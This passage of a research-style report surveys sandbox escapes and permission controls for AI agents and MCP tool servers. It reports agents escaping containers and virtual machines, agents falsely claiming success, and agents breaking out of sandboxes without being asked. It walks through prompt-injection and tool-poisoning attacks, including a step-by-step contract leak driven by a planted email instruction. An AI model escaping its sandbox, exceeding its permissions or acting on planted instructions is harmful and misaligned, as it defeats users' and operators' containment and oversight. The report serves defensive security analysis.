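The comparison between good and bad settings is much better supported than the bound. With the same prompt and budget, the three models that escaped from all eight misconfigured containers escaped from none of the hardened ones. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Removing dangerous settings evidently stops the quick and cheap escapes. Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends allowing such settings only if the task explicitly requires them.

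The test can't rank the two hardened containers, since both held. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. Someone choosing between a hardened container and gVisor therefore has to judge them mainly by their design, which favours gVisor because it exposes less of the real kernel to hostile code.

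### An ordinary virtual machine

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes what happened in the summer of 2026 when a tester at the firm challenged an AI agent to escape from an ordinary virtual machine.

The agent used GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work that the company could access in preview. The virtual machine ran on the tester's Linux computer. It used QEMU to simulate its devices and KVM, part of the Linux kernel, to run on the processor. The tester told the agent to break out and read a flag, and closed the known weaknesses after each round.

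| Barrier | Weaknesses the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| QEMU and KVM, host kernel not fully updated | A kernel flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier | Host machine crashed |
| Host kernel updated to the latest Debian 12 version | Two flaws in the networking library, one of them fixed without a security notice | Escape |
| QEMU and the networking library rebuilt from the latest source | Three previously unknown flaws and one kernel flaw that Debian 12 had not patched | Escape |
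| Firecracker | Kernel flaws that the Linux developers had already fixed | Host machine crashed |

Trail of Bits counts the first round as an escape because the tester had no doubt that the agent would have succeeded with some more work. Under SandboxEscapeBench's rule, it was a failure because the agent crashed the machine instead of reading the flag. That leaves two completed escapes from an ordinary virtual machine. The second matters more because the agent had to find new flaws. It worked for about 12 hours, dropping approaches that failed and testing others, with little help beyond someone restarting the computer when it froze.

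OpenAI reports similar work on other software in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. The company says its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attacker could have combined them to get past one of V8's internal sandboxes. The researchers confirmed the flaws and reported them to Google.

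The Trail of Bits experiment can't provide an escape rate because it involved one tester and one computer, and parts of the set-up made things easier for the agent. It used Debian 12, an older version of Linux chosen for its stability. The tester had switched off the kernel's protections against processor flaws, though the agent found those flaws too unreliable to use. The agent's program also ran on the host and connected to the virtual machine from outside, which gave it a chance to cheat. The tester accepted this because crashes were likely and anyone could check the final method.

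Even one escape shows that an up-to-date virtual machine will not always contain an agent. The escape took a specialised model half a day, with a complete set of tools and permission to use them.

Some defences blocked particular attacks. The agent found a flaw in the host's printing service, but AppArmor, a Linux system that limits which files a program can open, stopped it from using that flaw to reach the flag. The agent also found a flaw in QEMU's display code but couldn't use it because this virtual machine had no display. In both cases the agent then found another route. Removing unneeded features and restricting the rest makes an escape harder, but only through the routes those measures cover.

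### MicroVMs

Firecracker, Amazon's microVM software, did better. The agent froze the host machine but did not escape. The tester thought it might have escaped with more time, but judged Firecracker a much harder target than QEMU. As of August 2026, this was a good reason to prefer a microVM for running hostile code.

Firecracker's record has since worsened. Vercel, a cloud company that runs customers' code and the output of AI agents in Firecracker microVMs, opened a challenge with a $1 million prize pool in August. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that Vercel's chief executive confirmed a serious finding on October 3. Paulos Yibelo, a researcher at the security company pwn.ai, had discovered a previously unknown flaw that let code escape from a virtual machine to the host.

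The public details appeared on October 15. *PwnEscape* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the flaw was in the Linux kernel's network code on the host machine, not in KVM, so the name "KVM zero-day" was misleading. When Yibelo tested the flaw against Vercel's production sandboxes, it leaked host memory. In Yibelo's own laboratory, it allowed code to run as root on the host. Root access is the more serious harm, although leaked memory can contain other customers' secrets.

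OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026), a Russian news item of November 8, reports a further demonstration in which the same flaw let code leave a Firecracker virtual machine and run as root on the host. The August result was therefore correct for that agent and that amount of time, but code could already escape from Firecracker on an unpatched kernel. The published accounts credit a researcher and don't show an AI agent escaping by itself.

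Firecracker's small set of devices could not prevent this, because traffic from the virtual machine still passed through the host's kernel. The main remedy is to update the host's kernel. A virtual machine without a network connection would presumably not have exposed this flaw. Many tool servers, such as one that only reads a folder and returns text, need no network, so their users could remove this part of the risk by running them without one.

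Edera, which sells an isolation product for containers, tested it against the 18 SandboxEscapeBench scenarios. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* reports that the product blocked 16 outright. Of the other two, one involved a type of kernel attack that Edera describes as mitigated, and the other involved a mount that the operator had misconfigured. Edera gives the escape rate as zero "for a properly configured deployment".

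The vendor tested its own product, in scenarios that use weaknesses it already knew about. But the exception for the mount makes sense, because even better isolation can't distinguish hostile from legitimate access to a host folder that the operator has shared with the container. Claude Cowork had the same problem because its virtual machine shared the whole disk.

### Patching and the shared kernel

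The quickest successful escapes relied on dangerous settings, which users can correct today. Others used known flaws, which users can fix by updating. Neither careful settings nor quick updates are certain to help against flaws that nobody has reported.

Updates reach users after a delay that capable agents can exploit. A Linux distribution, the packaged version that people install, takes the kernel and other programs from their original developers and often adapts security fixes to older releases. In the second Trail of Bits round, the user had installed the latest Debian 12 kernel, but Debian still shipped an old networking library. The library's developers had fixed one of the two bugs in it without labelling the fix as a security matter, so there was no notice to prompt an update. The agent worked this out from the public code.

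Trail of Bits therefore recommends a distribution that updates quickly. A user can freeze a tool server and its dependencies and still install kernel updates as soon as they appear.

A virtual machine has two kernels to update, its own and the host's. The demonstration against Claude Cowork used a flaw in the kernel inside the virtual machine to gain root access there. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reports that the Linux developers fixed that flaw in mid-June 2026. An updated kernel inside the virtual machine would have blocked that step, even with the disk still shared.

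Careful settings can also protect against a flaw before anyone knows about it. Fanthomme cites a Linux flaw that had existed for about nine years when the Chinese technology company Tencent reported it. It let an ordinary user become root, and in one configuration it let a virtual machine write into the QEMU process on the host. On four of the five distributions Tencent tested, any user could reach the flaw only because a device file was open to everyone, so restricting access to that device would have protected those users throughout.

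A container depends on the host's kernel however it is configured. Marchand and colleagues therefore point to guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which considers ordinary containers generally too weak to serve as a strong boundary on their own. The NCSC recommends using at least a hypervisor, and adding container isolation inside the virtual machine to remove unneeded network access and other privileges.

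This advice still holds after the 2026 escapes from virtual machines, because it sets a minimum and doesn't guarantee containment, but the escapes make its second half more important. An attacker inside a hardened container in a virtual machine may need one flaw to get out of the container and others to get out of the virtual machine. An attacker who starts as root in the virtual machine, as the agent could in Trail of Bits' test, where it was free to do anything in the machine, doesn't have to get out of a container first.

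How well a virtual machine isolates tool servers depends partly on how many share it. Docker Desktop puts all its containers in one virtual machine, where they share a kernel. A hostile tool server that took over that kernel could read the secrets and mounted files of every other server in the virtual machine without reaching the host's kernel. A user who connects an agent to both an untrusted server and a payroll database would be safer with a separate virtual machine for each.

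Time limits may help too. The longest Trail of Bits attack took about 12 hours, and success in SandboxEscapeBench rose with the token budget. Trail of Bits recommends limiting how long an agent can work and giving it a fresh environment for each task, along with logging and active monitoring. If a server starts afresh for each request and runs for two minutes, an attacker has little time to search for new flaws. The protection is weaker if the attacker can develop the attack beforehand on another copy of the same public software.

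Neither SandboxEscapeBench nor the Trail of Bits test had a defender who could step in, so their results apply only to sandboxes that face an attacker without outside help. On a well-monitored machine, a crash or hours of failed attempts would be conspicuous.

### Network connections

An agent may be able to do harm without escaping its virtual machine. When Vercel launched its challenge, it said that isolation depends on both the microVM and the host's network controls, because a single overlooked network path can be enough to break isolation. The challenge turned up the kernel flaw, and a separate finding concerned the network controls.

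Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the security startup AIR found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter. The flaw could let an agent send data to unapproved destinations even if the virtual machine worked perfectly. An agent that only leaked data this way would score zero on SandboxEscapeBench, which counts only whether an agent reads a file on the host.

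Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) compares two ways to protect the same coding agent. A microVM isolates kernel attacks but doesn't filter network traffic. OpenShell can catch attempts to send data out, but it uses an ordinary container, so it can't stop a kernel attack. Red Hat recommends running both.

A fuller test of containment would have to put a secret inside the sandbox and record both whether the agent sent it out and whether the agent reached the host.

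### Ability and inclination

All these experiments told the agent to escape. They measure whether it can, not whether it would try during ordinary work.

Ability and willingness are hard to separate, even in a test of ability. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of its SandboxEscapeBench attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that later training may have weakened its skills as an agent. The model may instead have been less willing to try. It stopped before running out of tokens in 92% of its failed attempts, and about 46% of its attempts contained language that resembled a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 always kept trying until its budget ran out. A low score can therefore understate what a model could do with a different prompt.

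Checking the flag is necessary because agents can falsely claim success. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 87% of its failed attempts and GPT-OSS-120B in two thirds. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 never did.

The prompt in Escape's test said that the exercise was authorised, so the models had little reason to refuse. Fanthomme concludes that whether a model got out depended much more on its ability than on its safety training. That may be true of these 63 attempts, but the test can't show how the same models would behave if they came across an open Docker socket while summarising someone's notes.

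Some agents have tried to escape without being asked to. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) describes an agent at the security startup Armadin that tried to break out of its virtual machine during a basic capture-the-flag exercise. The agent reasoned that the flag might be accessible on the system behind the virtual machine. Armadin then added rules and context to keep its agents within the exercise. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish the task they had been given. It warns that better alignment doesn't necessarily reduce this risk, because more capable models are also better at finding ways around unwritten restrictions.

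Such cases are useful for judging the risk from a model's own misbehaviour, but of little use for judging the risk from a malicious tool server, whose code can attack the sandbox without involving the model. Planted instructions are an intermediate case, since the attacker supplies the goal but the model has to act on it. A user who installs a stranger's server should therefore choose a sandbox based on what an attacker could do, however well-behaved the model is.

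## Trials of narrower permissions

An agent in a working sandbox can still use everything its user has chosen to share with it. Narrower permissions reduce that access, so a subverted agent can do less harm inside the sandbox. MCP's rules and recent government guidance recommend narrower permissions, and researchers have begun to test how much they help.

### What the MCP rules require

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, "MUST" in capitals marks a requirement and "SHOULD" marks a recommendation. According to the protocol's overview, applications must "obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this is not a formal requirement, because the same page gives "must" its formal meaning only in capitals. The formal rule in the protocol's *Tools* (2026) is weaker and only recommends that a person be able to refuse tool calls.

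| Rule | Status | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Reject tokens issued for a different service | Required | Server |
| Check inputs and control access to tools | Required | Server |
| Distrust a server's labels for its own tools, unless the server is trusted | Required | Client application |
| Show the full command before a one-click installation | Required | Client application |
| Let a person refuse a tool call | Recommended | Client application |
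| Run local servers in a sandbox with minimal access | Recommended | Client application |
| Start with few permissions and add more when needed | Recommended | Both |

Even the requirements work only if developers follow them. A server that ignores them can still exchange valid messages, and according to the overview, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Enforcement has to come from something that can refuse a request, such as an online service that checks tokens or an operating system that blocks access to a file.

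The rules on scopes, the named permissions attached to an OAuth token, also allow broad access. If a server's first request for authorization names no scopes, the client application requests every scope the server lists. According to the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, a general-purpose application usually can't judge which of an unfamiliar server's scopes it needs, so the user decides on the consent screen. But the same guidance warns that users abandon consent screens with too many scopes. It also says applications should keep the scopes they already have when they request new ones, so a token that starts out narrow can gain permissions over weeks of use.

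The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol makes some limits easier to enforce. Every request to a remote server must now carry the tool's name in a header, which a gateway can check without reading the whole message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). For example, a gateway could let an agent search a database but block calls to the tool that deletes records. Servers may also list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. Local servers that communicate over standard input and output don't use these headers.

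### Government guidance

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published the joint guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The Directorate's announcement (2026) advises organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks and enforce strict privilege controls. Insurance Business' *Five Eyes warning* reports that the guidance also recommends issuing credentials only when an agent needs them, keeping higher-risk agents in separate environments, and requiring human approval for actions that are hard to undo.

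The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published the same month, gives more specific advice. It recommends blocking a server's access to any files and internal networks it doesn't need, and grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. It also recommends a proxy that limits outgoing connections to particular web addresses and access methods. Checking the method can help separate downloads from uploads, although an agent could still hide data in the address it requests.

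The NSA also points out that MCP has no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts. Its document describes several incidents but doesn't test how much its recommendations would have helped.

### AgentBound's permission lists

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, adapt Android's app permissions to tool servers. They first released the work in October 2025, and the conference version of July 2026 has the current figures. The system works like this:

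1. The developer supplies a manifest, a short file listing the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or making network connections. The vocabulary has fewer than 20 entries, and the system forbids anything the manifest leaves out.
2. If there is no manifest, an AI agent reads the server's code and documentation and drafts one. It does this five times, and a second agent merges the drafts.
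3. At launch, the user turns each general entry into a specific permission, for example by choosing a folder and deciding whether the server may change it.
4. A program called AgentBox starts the unmodified server in a Docker container with only the approved folders and environment values. It looks up the numerical addresses of the approved websites and blocks all other outgoing traffic.

Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for 296 popular servers and asked the developers of 96 of those servers to check them. Seventeen developers confirmed their manifest, four rejected it, four were still discussing it and 71 didn't reply. The published accuracy of 80.9% is therefore based only on the 21 developers who confirmed or rejected their manifest, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 58% to 95%.

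They also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests agreed with these on 787 of 816 individual permissions (96.4%). That figure is inflated because most servers need only a few permissions, and correctly leaving out the camera or microphone counts as agreement. The whole manifest matched for 28 of the 48 servers (58%).

Of the 29 differences, 23 were permissions that the generated manifest left out and 6 were extra. Leaving out a permission is usually the safer mistake because, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued, people notice when access is refused.

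A correct manifest can still allow too much. According to the generated manifests, 83.1% of the 296 servers need outgoing network access and 74.1% need to read files. But permission to read files could cover one folder or the user's entire home folder. The user chooses which at launch, and the accuracy tests didn't cover that choice.

### Attacks that AgentBound blocked and missed

To test enforcement, the team wrote a server that tries to steal an SSH key. Without AgentBound, the server read the key and sent it out. When AgentBound blocked only network access, the server could read the key but not send it. When AgentBound also restricted file access, the server couldn't read the key.

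In a later test on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBound could stop the attacks on eight, including two that secretly switched to an attacker's web address. It couldn't stop the attacks on five others, and it could stop only some of the attacks on the last server, which combined several.

In the five failures, the attacks needed only access that the permissions allowed. One server, for instance, had a flaw that let an attacker alter its database queries, and it needed database access to do its job. The team wrote or checked the manifests by hand, and a tester who knew the purpose of the experiment approved the permissions. The results therefore apply to well-chosen permissions, and an ordinary user might approve broader ones.

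AgentBound slowed servers only slightly. It added between 89 and 433 milliseconds to the startup times of five servers, and less than a millisecond on average to later operations such as reading a file. The startup times exclude downloading and installing the server's packages, so users may wait longer.

AgentBox may also leave a gap during installation, because it installs the server's package before it closes the network. Docker attaches folders and environment values when it creates a container, so a malicious package might be able to send them out during installation. The team didn't test this. Installing the package beforehand, in a container without the user's files or secrets, would avoid the problem.

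### How carefully models use their access

A permission list limits a server's access, but the model determines how the remaining access is used. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily planted instructions could make models misuse that access. The study connected agents to ten real tool servers with 122 tools, including servers for email, local files, the Notion workspace and Alibaba's cloud.

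A language model wrote 100 ordinary tasks and 50 malicious requests, and gave each malicious request a plausible justification. The malicious requests called for stealing or destroying data, disrupting cloud systems, tampering with the user's work or exhausting resources. The test system then planted them in the agents' work as instructions.

Each model was tested in two modes, with 500 combinations of an ordinary task and a malicious request in each. In step-by-step mode, the agent chose each tool after seeing the previous result. In planning mode, it wrote a complete plan first and used it as a guide.

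| Model | Attacks that succeeded, step by step | Attacks that succeeded, with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Planning helped three of the four models. The models were also more cautious about severe damage and sometimes asked for confirmation before destroying data or disrupting a cloud system. But most of these attacks still succeeded.

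The average over both modes, 84.8%, is a poor estimate for current products because the models date from 2025 or earlier, newer ones may resist better, and the agents had no filters, approval prompts or other added defences. Zhang and colleagues also don't define exactly when an attack counted as successful. They suggest that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions better, but four models from four companies are too few to establish this, and GPT-5 resisted best in planning mode.

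The servers ran in a container throughout. The container protected the researchers' machine and made it easy to reset, but it didn't prevent the attacks, because the agents could carry them out with tools they already had.

### Approval prompts, allow-lists and logs

A client application can check the model's choices before acting on them. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, measured how many do. They used a language model to classify 1,723 client applications from GitHub, and its labels matched theirs in at least 96% of the cases they checked.

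| Control | What it does | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Records connections, tool calls or errors | 90.8% |
| Allow-list | Blocks servers or tools that the user has not enabled | 77.2% |
| Approval prompt | Pauses a tool call until the user accepts or refuses | 37.2% |

Only 37.2% of applications have the confirmation step that the MCP specification recommends. One in five has neither an allow-list nor an approval prompt, so the model can call any connected tool.

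These shares don't show how many users have each protection, because a project with few users counts as much as a popular one. Almost a third of the applications are developer tools or infrastructure, where a prompt may be less useful than in a personal assistant.

Logging is the most common control but the weakest at prevention, because it only helps someone investigate afterwards. An allow-list keeps unused tools away from the model, but once the user enables a file-sharing tool, the list doesn't restrict which files the model shares or with whom.

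An approval prompt can show exactly what the model is about to do, but too many prompts make people careless. The ordinary tasks in Zhang and colleagues' paper needed an average of 5.67 tools, so ten such tasks would produce about 57 prompts if each tool required one.

It makes more sense to save prompts for actions that send data out or are hard to undo. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. The user had not explicitly approved either action. A prompt would have given the user a chance to refuse, and a booking system with proper access controls would not have let one customer's assistant remove another customer.

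### Whether useful agents need broad access

One objection to narrow permissions is that agents are useful because they handle varied tasks, and nobody can predict which tools they will need. The evidence partly supports this. The 100 ordinary tasks in Zhang and colleagues' test used 96 different combinations of tools, but real work is probably more repetitive because the researchers rejected tasks that were too similar. MCP's fallback to requesting every scope also exists because client applications can't easily predict which scopes they will need.

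But an agent that needs many tools over a month rarely needs them all at once. The average task in that test needed fewer than 5% of the 122 tools, so a client application that granted access one task at a time could withhold the rest.

In Zhang and colleagues' test, the agent's plan only guided the model, and most attacks still worked. A client application could instead have the agent write its plan before it reads any outside text, and then allow only the tools listed in the plan. A planted instruction couldn't add a tool, though it could still make the agent misuse a listed one.

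Narrowing permissions is harder when each step depends on what the agent has just read. An agent investigating a software fault may discover halfway through that it needs a database. It would have to ask for more access, and the user may not be able to tell whether the task or a planted instruction prompted the request. Temporary access also has to end with the task, or the permissions will accumulate.

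Read-only defaults prevent a different set of attacks. About 64% of the malicious requests in the test had a purpose other than stealing data, and most of those would have required changing something. Users can grant write access when a task requires it. The mount or the token should enforce the limit, because Oliveira and Fiser found that some servers' own read-only modes don't work. But read-only access does little to keep information secret if the agent has another tool that can send it out.

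Using separate servers for separate duties helps only if the same model doesn't control them all. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to a client that already used a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server's tool descriptions misled the model into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages. To hide the attack, the server showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use. The two servers were already separate programs, so the remedy would have been to use separate agents, one for private messages and another for untrusted servers.

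Separate agents are less convenient, because someone has to pass results between them. The NSA also warns that one agent's output can carry planted instructions to the next. Passing results in a fixed format, such as a date and an amount, leaves much less room for instructions than free text does.

These measures largely answer the objection for routine office work, because the user usually knows which folder or account a task involves. They work less well for coding agents, which may need to run commands, change files and read text written by strangers in the same task. For coding agents, a virtual machine with copies of the files and no valuable secrets may be more practical than predicting every permission.

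### How two reasonable tools can leak a file

Suppose a company connects an assistant to two tool servers. The email server can only read the user's inbox. The file server can read one folder of contracts and share a file with any email address, because the user often sends contracts to clients. Each server runs in its own hardened container and can connect only to the online service it needs.

On its own, the email server can bring in a stranger's instructions, but it has no access to the contracts and can't send anything. The file server can send contracts out, but it doesn't read messages from strangers. Together, they can leak a contract:

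1. The user asks the assistant to summarise the morning's email.
2. The email server returns the messages, including one with a planted instruction.
3. The model follows the instruction and chooses a contract from the folder.
4. The model asks the file server to share it with the stranger's address, and the server does so.

Neither server exceeded its permissions, and no code escaped from a container. The table shows how far different controls would help.

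| Control | Effect on this leak |
|---|---|
| Container or virtual machine around each server | None, because both servers stay inside |
| Permission list for each server | None, because the file server may read and share contracts |
| Network filter based on addresses | None, because the file goes through the approved storage service |
| Allow-list of tools | None once the user has enabled both servers |
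| Log | Helps the company discover the leak afterwards |
| Access granted per task | Prevents it, because summarising email doesn't require the file server |
| Read-only file server | Prevents it, but the user has to share contracts by hand |
| List of approved recipients | Prevents it unless the stranger is on the list |
| Approval prompt with the file and recipient | Prevents it if the user notices the unfamiliar address |
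| Separate agents for email and files | Prevents it unless the instruction passes from one to the other |

The leak becomes harder to prevent if the user instead asks the assistant to email clients the contracts they request, because this task requires both servers and the ability to share files. Granting access per task no longer helps, and a read-only file server can't complete the task. A list of approved recipients and a well-designed prompt can still prevent the leak.

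Bühler and colleagues tested a similar combination. They poisoned a time server's description with an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through another server. AgentBound didn't stop this, because the time server needed no access to the payments and the payment server was allowed to make them. Limiting who could receive payments would have addressed the problem more directly.

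The client application and a gateway in front of all the servers can both apply rules about how the model combines servers, because every call passes through them. The headers in the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol give a gateway the tool's name, but they include other details, such as the recipient, only if the server's developer marks them for inclusion. The protocol advises against marking personal information, which can include an email address, so a gateway that checks recipients will usually have to read the full message.
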